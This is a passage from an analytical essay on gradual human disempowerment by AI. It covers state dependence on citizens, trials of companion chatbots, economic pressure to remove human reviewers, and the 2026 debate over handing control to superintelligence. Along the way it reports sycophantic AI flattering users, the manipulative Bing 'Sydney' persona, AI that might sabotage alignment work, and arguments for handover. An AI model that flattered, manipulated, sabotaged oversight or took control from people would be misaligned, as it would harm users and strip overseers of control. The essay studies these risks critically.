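Norway is the best-known case. Its public wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion from oil, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, cautions that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a working legal system, long before it found oil.

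Norway shows that a democracy can stay healthy when a large part of its revenue comes from oil rather than from its citizens. But about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, most Norwegians have jobs, and people staff the courts, schools and army. No oil state has been able to do without people in all these roles, so these states don't show what would happen if a government could.

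### Did democracy arise because states needed people?

Duvenaud goes further than the resource curse argument, claiming that liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. If he is right, democracy could fade once free and educated citizens no longer give a country an advantage.

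The timing fits fairly well, since mass democracy appeared in the same period as industry and conscript armies, which both needed large numbers of capable people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their populations for taxes and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

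But needing educated people has not been enough to produce democracy. The Soviet Union needed engineers, factory workers and a mass army. It trained huge numbers of people for these roles but did not let them choose their government. Democracy has also arisen without that need, as in India, which gave every adult the vote in its first general election, in 1951–52, when fewer than one in five Indians could read.

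Even the history of schooling supports the theory less than it seems to. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose research Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that many governments built public schools after violent unrest to teach the population to obey. Such a government needs its people not to rebel. That need might give people some protection even if their work were worthless, as long as they could still rebel.

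After 1980, oil money helped autocracies stay autocratic, as one would expect if rulers share power partly because they need their subjects. It does not appear to have destroyed established democracies. This evidence therefore supports Duvenaud's theory better as an account of how democracies begin than as a prediction of how they end. He bases the prediction on his view that countries that restrict liberties would outcompete those that do not, and that any party in power would feel forced to restrict liberties too. That could happen even if all of a country's voters and politicians wanted to remain free, but no one has yet shown that repression would bring such an advantage.

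Estimates of the danger vary widely. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, a figure that includes sudden takeovers by AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, a severe outcome that is not the most likely one.

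### Would people notice and reverse it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, challenges the theory most directly. It argues that if AI systems are truthful and do what their users want, they should warn people that they are losing control and help them regain it. The process would also be slow enough for people to study as it happened, whereas a coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond.

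The notes ask how the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would lose power in practice. There are only a few dozen such people, and superintelligent advisers could tell each of them where events were heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep because anyone who broke one could expect retaliation. The author guesses that, if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of every human is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

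This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for people outside the small group that would keep it. Even on the notes' account, states could stop serving citizens whose labour they no longer need, and power could collect in the hands of a few owners, executives and officials. For someone who owns no shares and holds no office, that outcome may look much like the one the paper describes.

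The objection also depends on people wanting honest advice. The notes sketch a scenario in which about 20 companies build the most advanced AI and hundreds more sell products based on it. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Those who listen to more candid AI hold back from the most profitable uses of the technology, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Truthful advice is available, but too few people act on it. The author found this version of the theory more convincing than expected, but still less convincing than the danger of a deliberate seizure of power.

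Such a world depends on AI being somewhat misaligned, which might not last, according to the notes. Millions of AI systems would work on alignment much faster than people can. They might solve the remaining problems, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be the more familiar one, AI seeking power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who see what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could set off a political upheaval that changes or stops its development, and calls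 this a "social singularity".

Countries may also respond differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might cope better than the United States, and that the Chinese government has its own ways to control how companies use AI. These differences make a single worldwide decline in people's influence less likely. But countries that kept people in charge would still face competitive pressure, because they would have to trade with, and perhaps defend themselves against, countries that did not.

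It is easier to predict that people will resist than that they will succeed. The machine-breakers lost, even though Britain then depended on workers far more than an automated state would. Jedlička acknowledges that a government might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out. His criticism therefore casts more doubt on the prediction that the decline would be smooth than on the fear of where it would lead.

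Constitutions also protect people, because they make rights hard to remove even after the reasons for granting them have gone. The experience of Norway and India suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. If so, it matters a great deal whether countries settle who controls AI and its profits before they stop needing their workers.

However, a constitution works only if judges are willing to rule against the government and officials are willing to obey the judges. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which existing laws stay in place, people still vote and ministers still sign laws, but voters and ministers rely on AI systems to tell them what their options are. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar loss of human control. In the simulation, people can no longer regain control after 15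 to 20 years, and safeguards such as formal rights to contest decisions delay this only to between 25 and 35 years. These dates deserve little weight because they follow from the equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real governments. The more useful idea is that officials who never make difficult decisions may forget how to make them, even if they still have the legal power to do so.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

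Both sides expect AI to do much more of the work of government, so they cannot settle their disagreement by measuring the amount of automation. They would learn more by checking whether people lose rights and public services where the state stops depending on them, and whether people can take a task back from AI when they want to.

For taxes, researchers could follow the oil studies and compare democracies that come to get most of their revenue from AI companies with similar democracies that do not. If the first group spent less on schools and health and began to restrict protest or voting, that would strongly support the dependence theory. If it continued to treat its citizens as well as before, that would begin to suggest that the Norwegian example is a general rule. Health spending may be a better indicator than school spending, since a government might cut job training because there were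 no jobs to train for.

For armies and police, it matters how many people would have to refuse an illegal order to stop it. Soldiers in an army of 10,000 can refuse, and replacing them with 10,000 drones that one general can command removes that check. Putting the drones under the joint control of a legislature, a court and several commanders might preserve some of it. The critics' case would be stronger if governments adopted joint control while still competing with rivals, and kept to it in a crisis.

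Courts allow the most precise test. If an automated system denies someone a disability payment, the test is whether that person can bring the case before a human judge, whether the judge can find out why the system refused, and whether the agency obeys a ruling against it. The rate of successful appeals is not enough by itself, because it could fall either because judges had stopped thinking for themselves or because the system had stopped making mistakes. An auditor could tell the difference by adding decisions known to be wrong to the judges' caseload and counting how many they overturned.

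The clearest evidence against the dependence theory would be a government or large company that took an important function back from AI because the people affected demanded it, even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make such reversals rare, and rarer as AI improves. If they were common even among close rivals, people could still stop the drift. But if only executives and heads of government could bring them about, most people would have lost their power even though some humans still held it.

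## People as companions, audiences and makers of culture

Someone without a job or political influence can still be a good friend, a mother or the only tenor in a village choir. The collapse of wages would not end these roles, because they don't depend on pay. But they would shrink if friends, children and fellow singers came to prefer machines.

### How machines could displace people from unpaid roles

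Advisers are probably the easiest to replace, because the person asking mostly wants a good answer. In a survey of 3,800 young Europeans, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026). People close to them still ranked highest. A superintelligence would give better advice than any relative, at any hour, and people who no longer call a relative for advice may stop calling at all.

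AI could also take over teaching within families and among friends. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) found that teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France already use chatbots as tutors, advisers and companions. Small children cannot choose who brings them up, so parents themselves would make the first decisions to hand over their role. A tired father might let an AI read the bedtime story, then help with homework, then settle quarrels, each time for a good reason.

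Friends and partners get tired, disagree and have troubles of their own. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people can get unlimited patience and affection from others, while AI can easily supply both. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,075 participants. After three weeks with a flattering AI, people were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts. Most preferred the flattering version to other styles because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

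Amateur artists face a milder threat than professionals. A machine could write a better wedding song than the bride's brother, but the guests want to hear his. Amateurs' audiences may be easier to replace than the amateurs themselves. Amateur poets often read one another's work because readers are hard to find, and an AI that reads every draft attentively would remove that reason to meet.

Roles that rest on mutual need should last longer. Two elderly neighbours who shop and cook for each other, for example, each know that the other would struggle alone. But if machines did the shopping and cooking, the neighbours would no longer need each other's help, and only the wish to matter to someone would remain.

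Mortality makes people harder to replace as companions, especially lifelong partners, parents and old friends. A friend who spends an afternoon at a hospital bedside gives up one of a limited number of afternoons, while an AI that can hold a million conversations at once gives up nothing by holding one more. A couple who marry at thirty forgo other possible lives and know that one of them will probably bury the other. A widow can tell a newly bereaved neighbour how she got through the first winter, drawing on experience that a machine lacks. However, people might notice that a machine's company lacks something and still choose it most evenings.

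### What surveys show about AI companions

In 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with AI companions must have had human friends too. Among those with AI friends, almost half of Australians but only 12% of Poles rated the relationship as high quality.

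Participants who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. For instance, moving to a new city could make a student lonely and leave more evenings free for chatbots.

National trends can suggest the opposite, but they don't show that chatbots reduce loneliness. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while Australians were using chatbots in increasingly personal ways.

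Studies that follow the same people over time provide slightly stronger evidence. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up more intense use spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being. But other events could explain these results. For example, someone whose closest friend moved away that year might have both chatted more with the bots and seen fewer people. The nearly two thirds of users who did not complete the second survey may also have differed from those who did.

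### What controlled trials show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to talk, so this is another correlation. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether ChatGPT itself had changed anyone's loneliness.

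*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among 183 participants. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

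In another trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall at about 9%. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but had no greater effect on loneliness.

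In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an AI acted as if it wanted a relationship with people. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to this behavior, and added or subtracted it to make the model warmer or cooler. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

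At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people's sadness at parting from the AI grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Warm versions and emotional topics together produced one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people, compared with cool versions and political topics. The warm versions did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health. People became most attached to a moderately warm AI, and Kirk and colleagues found that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

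In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and that group also had more contact with people in person. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. This supports the worry that people can lose company by getting their answers from AI, even if they never wanted a machine as a friend.

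The finding needs a second trial. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness.

None of these trials shows that a few weeks with a companion chatbot makes an ordinary person lonelier or brings a lasting benefit. People with little human company may gain more. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness fell among those given an AI care robot compared with those without one. All of the chatbots were far weaker than a superintelligence, which might supply whatever they lacked.

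### Can a machine make someone feel needed?

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, suspects that talking with Sam lacked the chance to give something back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. If she is right, mutual need protects human friendship even when a machine listens better.

A machine could pretend to need people, though. *Digital bridges to social connection* combines two studies of robotic pets, a cat and a seal, with two of conversational robots. The pets reduced loneliness among older people in care homes, while the conversational robots had no clear effect. Two studies of each are far too few to settle the matter, but people can look after a robotic seal even though it gives no advice. Fang and colleagues also cite research on Replika users who became emotionally dependent on a companion partly because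 they felt it had needs they had to meet.

An AI that only pretended to need people would not satisfy those who care whether it is conscious. But their judgement of whether it is conscious can change. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm AI raised people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100 compared with a month with a cool one, although most people still thought AI systems were not conscious. A single conversation had no such effect.

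### Culture that no longer needs human carriers

The participants changed their minds about AI consciousness after at most three and a half hours of conversation. Kulveit and colleagues consider what might happen if machines shaped beliefs and customs throughout society. They treat culture as an evolving system in which ideas, habits and songs compete for people to adopt them and pass them on. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread like parasites by exploiting people's weaknesses.

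Even ideas that harm the people who hold them have needed living people to pass them on. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century. Because they had no children, the faith depended on converts and adopted orphans, and only a handful of members remain today. Practices that ruined whole communities also tended to disappear with those communities.

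That check weakens if machines make culture, select it and pass it on. One AI could write a political story, another could recommend it and a third could summarise it for its user. The story could then spread without benefiting any human reader, and an ideology could outlast the people it had ruined. Ideas that AI systems reproduce easily would have an advantage.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote articles about them, and both ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because machines could copy it easily.

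Machines could also speed up cultural change. People took years to learn to distrust spam and to recognise the risks of social media. AI could test new ways of holding their attention much faster than they learned those lessons. Opting out might be difficult if most conversation and entertainment passed through AI, just as it is hard to deal with a court without a lawyer. Human culture might survive as many Indigenous cultures in North America do today, with elaborate art and wide distribution but little influence over the society around them.

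The old check was never very strong. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without destroying the society that practised it. Losing the check would therefore matter most for practices so harmful that no human community could have kept them up for long.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still control the demand for culture if they owned most of the wealth. They would decide which songs to play even if machines wrote all of them, and few would pay for an ideology that called for their deaths. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, while others, including later generations, would copy those who were flourishing. The author admits that this is no guarantee, and that very anti-human cultures could develop if people lost their wealth and legal protection.

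The reply assumes that people can see which choices are good for them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, many participants came to want the AI more as they enjoyed it less, so demand can be a poor measure of benefit. Loneliness is also easy to hide, and people may take a generation to copy those who flourish, while machine-made culture changes every week. Consumer choice would probably stop a cult of death, but it seems much less likely to stop people from slowly replacing their friends with a pleasant habit.

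### Societies that depend only on one another

People could also protect their place in each other's lives by forming societies in which only the members' own efforts count. A choir doesn't replace its tenor with a recording of a better one, because its members want to sing together. Chess clubs, religious orders and groups of football supporters have their own rituals and ranks, and their members seldom care that outsiders are more skilled or find these activities pointless. A society like this would still need food and housing, but its members could get affection and standing entirely from one another. A better machine could not take a role that the rules reserve for a person, as when a religion requires a human priest, though the arrangement lasts only as long as the members care about it.

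Unlike the founders, children born into such a society would not have chosen it, and they would know that the outside world offered tireless companions and personalized entertainment. If couples have six children each, a community can keep its size when only a third of the children stay. If couples have two, it shrinks as soon as anyone leaves, unless newcomers join.

The Amish restrict modern technology and have large families, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults, partly because leaving is hard. Amish schooling usually ends at about 14, and baptised members who leave may be shunned by their relatives. Superintelligence would make leaving easier in some ways, since an AI could teach a young person whatever school had left out, so a society that relied on keeping its children ignorant could lose many of them at once.

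It could offer them a place where others count on them. An Amish teenager does work that the family relies on, and a thirteen-year-old in a small choir may be one of only two altos. Few children would have such a role in a world where machines did everything better. In the Gallup survey, young people with no strong friendships of any kind stood out for having no trusted adult outside the family, which suggests that adults might matter here too, though this is again only a correlation.

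The student trial is somewhat encouraging. When it ended, those who had texted another student were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had chatted with Sam. But the researchers had found their partners for them, and Sam was not a superintelligence. A society that wanted to keep its children would have to match them itself, and would need enough of them to do so. Each teenager who left would make it a little duller for the rest, so a small community could empty quickly even if most of its children would have stayed in a larger one.

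## Who steers when machines decide better

A choir or a religious community can keep its own rules only if whoever governs the country allows it. People govern now, but a superintelligence might plan flood defences, set interest rates and command armies better than any official. Any human with the power to delay or overrule it would then tend to make the results worse.

### Why competitors drop human checks

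Suppose an AI decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A human reviewer catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions. She fixes 50 decisions and spoils 18, so the insurer should keep her. If a better AI gets only 10 claims wrong, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 20. Let p be the AI's error rate, c the fraction of errors the reviewer catches and f the fraction of correct decisions she overturns. Her work reduces the number of errors only if

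c·p > f·(1 − p), or p > f/(c + f).

With these figures, the review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.8%. The reviewer's salary and the delay she causes raise that threshold, and she will probably catch a smaller fraction of a better AI's mistakes because they are harder to spot.

An insurer that drops the review can then settle claims faster and charge less, and its rivals have to follow. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who thinks this is the general pattern. Roon writes that it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever goals they started with. AI companies are an early example. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to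 ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. A reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse may still be worth keeping if she would stop one disastrous order, such as an order to fire on a crowd. People may also reject a decision-maker even if it rarely makes mistakes. But competitors have little reason to keep a reviewer for these benefits, because such disasters are rare and most of the harm would fall on someone else.

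### Lending a decision and giving it away

A government delegates a task when it asks an AI to design a flood barrier and then decides whether to build it. It delegates an office when the AI runs the flood agency, spending the budget and opening the sluices without asking for approval, but parliament can still dismiss it. It transfers authority permanently when nobody can dismiss the AI or change the rule that put it in charge.

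One can tell these apart by asking whether people understand the choice, could refuse it and could reverse it. A legal right to refuse or reverse it is not enough. A parliament that may dismiss the AI has still given away control if no engineers are left who can work the sluices. A country cannot really refuse to automate its army if a rival's automated army would then overrun it. People can make an informed choice without following every technical detail, as patients do before surgery, but they need to know what they are giving up and get advice from someone other than the system that would gain the power.

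In a *handover*, people deliberately give AI lasting control over humanity's future direction, whereas the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is unplanned. Both could have the same result if governments delegated one office after another to AI and then found that they could not take any of them back.

### The case for a handover

The dispute of late 2026 grew largely out of *Against Against Handover*, an October essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He treats government as a service and describes five arrangements, from an AI that acts as a limited guardian to one with full control. In the fifth, which he calls "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reads him as favouring this version and quotes him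 as saying he would rather let such an AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity".

Running a flood agency is much like supplying water, a service for which it makes little sense to insist on a worse supplier because that supplier is human. Deciding whether to flood a village to save a city is less like a service, because people disagree about what a good outcome would be, and settling such disagreements is much of what governments do.

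Alexander had described a more limited handover in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Once people are very certain that AI systems are fully aligned, they would give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. A president would still make the everyday decisions, but if he attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. Alexander argues that the dangers remaining after alignment, such as broken treaties and nuclear war, come from people.

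Even this guardian would need a lot of judgement. If a president postponed an election during an epidemic, the AI would have to decide whether this was a sensible precaution or the start of a coup. If nobody could overrule its decision, the AI would have permanent authority, even if it rarely used that authority.

Other supporters appeal to the quality of machines' decisions. According to Axios, they point to self-driving cars and argue that once statistics show machines drive more safely, people ought to drive much less. The comparison is limited, because a passenger still chooses where to go and nearly everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. An essay published by Forethought in June goes further, arguing that AI systems able to reflect on moral philosophy would be likelier than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. To the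 worry that this would disenfranchise people, it replies that the default course could disenfranchise far more beings, since future digital minds might have no political rights at all. That reply will persuade only readers who give such minds considerable moral weight, and even for them it shows only that a different group might lose more, while people would still be disenfranchised.

### Consent, conflict and the lack of alternatives

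Teslo's main objection is about consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or when most of humanity would have agreed to live under one. She also doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. An employee at a large AI company told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and that it was still much better than everyone dying.

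A referendum might meet part of this objection, since people could knowingly vote for a handover. But it would be unfair to bind their grandchildren to the result. Ordinary democratic decisions are tolerable partly because the losers can try again, and a permanent transfer of authority would take away that chance.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) objects to the idea of an AI aligned with humanity as a whole. He argues that even one person is a coalition of competing wishes, so nobody has a single coherent will that a machine could carry out for them. In his view, any permanent settlement between such wills creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. Zhou states for the record that he does not consent, and he thinks the only future worth building is one in which people improve themselves instead of having everything solved for them.

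This is a good argument against asking an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. It is weaker against a guardian that only prevents nuclear war, because people with very different aims can all want to avoid one. Human governments also create losers, some of them for centuries, so Zhou's argument depends on those losers keeping some chance to reverse the result.

Mowshowitz agrees that handing over control is "deeply unwanted", but as far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligence either involves something worse or would quickly collapse. His example is computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal that people stay in control by monitoring AI systems and keeping the aligned ones far enough ahead to hold back the misaligned ones. Barak himself says the world is not on course to achieve this. Mowshowitz adds that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that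 Barak has no good way to set one.

One reply is that Mowshowitz's list of options is too short. *what is it to solve the alignment problem* argues that people could count the problem as solved if they controlled their superintelligences and got useful work out of them, without ever building one they would happily give arbitrary power. If so, solving alignment doesn't create a need to hand over control. But competitive pressure remains, and it is the main reason Mowshowitz's claim is hard to dismiss. A group that tightly controls its superintelligence may lose to one that does not. Mowshowitz bases his claim on the plans he knows. He doesn't prove that no stable plan can exist, and he asks for someone to come up with one.

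### The November exchange

On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that chief executive Dario Amodei had advocated human control in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

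Mills contrasted this with statements by Anthropic's rivals, none of whom had named the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

She also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he had said that society would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

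Amodei replied the same day in a post quoted in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). He treated the automation of particular tasks as a separate matter. AI that drives cars or designs cancer drugs could save many lives, while AI that builds its own successors might need limits. He also said that people may want to take part in some activities that AI does better, so that they keep understanding and controlling what matters to them, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026).

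Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He wrote that they repeated slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*). Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

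Both accounts may be accurate, because they concern different degrees of delegation. Amodei denied wanting AI to govern, while most of the remarks Mills cited are about tasks or offices, which a legislature could in principle take back. The economy in Amodei's essay comes closer to government, since whoever distributes income has power over everyone who needs it, but he offered it as a possibility.

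Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Nobody has good figures on how common the view is. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support a handover. OpenAI's Dean Ball calls the idea a "silent consensus", but the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects that description. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about Ball's description.

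The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that nobody voted for a project to build machines that replace people, and that the public would not vote for it if asked. This complaint applies to all of these companies.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls from 2026 support Lovely's guess about the public, at least in the United States. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from The Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News/YouGov, and Fox News.

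| Poll | Dates, sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
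| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |

Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions within two weeks of each other, but 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55% of CBS's. Quinnipiac's options mentioned safety evaluations, which may explain much of the gap. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

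The polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about who should be in charge. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. It also reports that 72% opposed legal rights for AI and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

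These people were rejecting futures that AI companies describe as success, so better alignment would not by itself win them over. But people's answers about an imagined world can change once they live in something like it. They also may not act as they say they would, as with the readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment. Someone who wants humans to make all major decisions may still let an AI choose his mortgage. The polls are strong evidence that Americans have not consented to a handover, but much weaker evidence about whether they would resist one that happened gradually, through small conveniences.

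### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The most detailed plan for keeping people in charge is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. *AI 2040* argues that if the current AI race continues, people will lose effective control as AI systems become superintelligent. Even if companies aligned their systems, a tiny group or one person might command the world's only superintelligences for some months.

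In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Few factories can make advanced chips, so the two governments jointly control where new chips go. They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power use of data centres, and by the project's estimate find 98.5% of them. All these chips go to sites that both sides can inspect. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the greatest human geniuses. These systems work on alignment inside secured data centres until people trust them enough to go further.

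If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has built since the deal began. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It is meant to leave a country that breaks the deal no better placed than before.

For the delay to last, both governments must keep preferring the deal to cheating. Uneven economic growth alone could upset this. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's after ten years. The plan therefore also confines the fastest growth to zones that both countries monitor. The delay also depends on dangerous AI continuing to require large numbers of chips. If a university laboratory could eventually train it, inspectors could not realistically find every offender.

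Alexander does not think the delay could last more than a few decades. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The project calculates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Starting the process may be harder than sustaining it. In September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, assumes a wiser American government, and the group presents the deal as a recommendation, not a forecast. The launch post calls it the "least bad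 plan" the group knows of, and the next day its lead author published a list of unresolved questions about its feasibility (Larsen, 2026, in *Plan A*).

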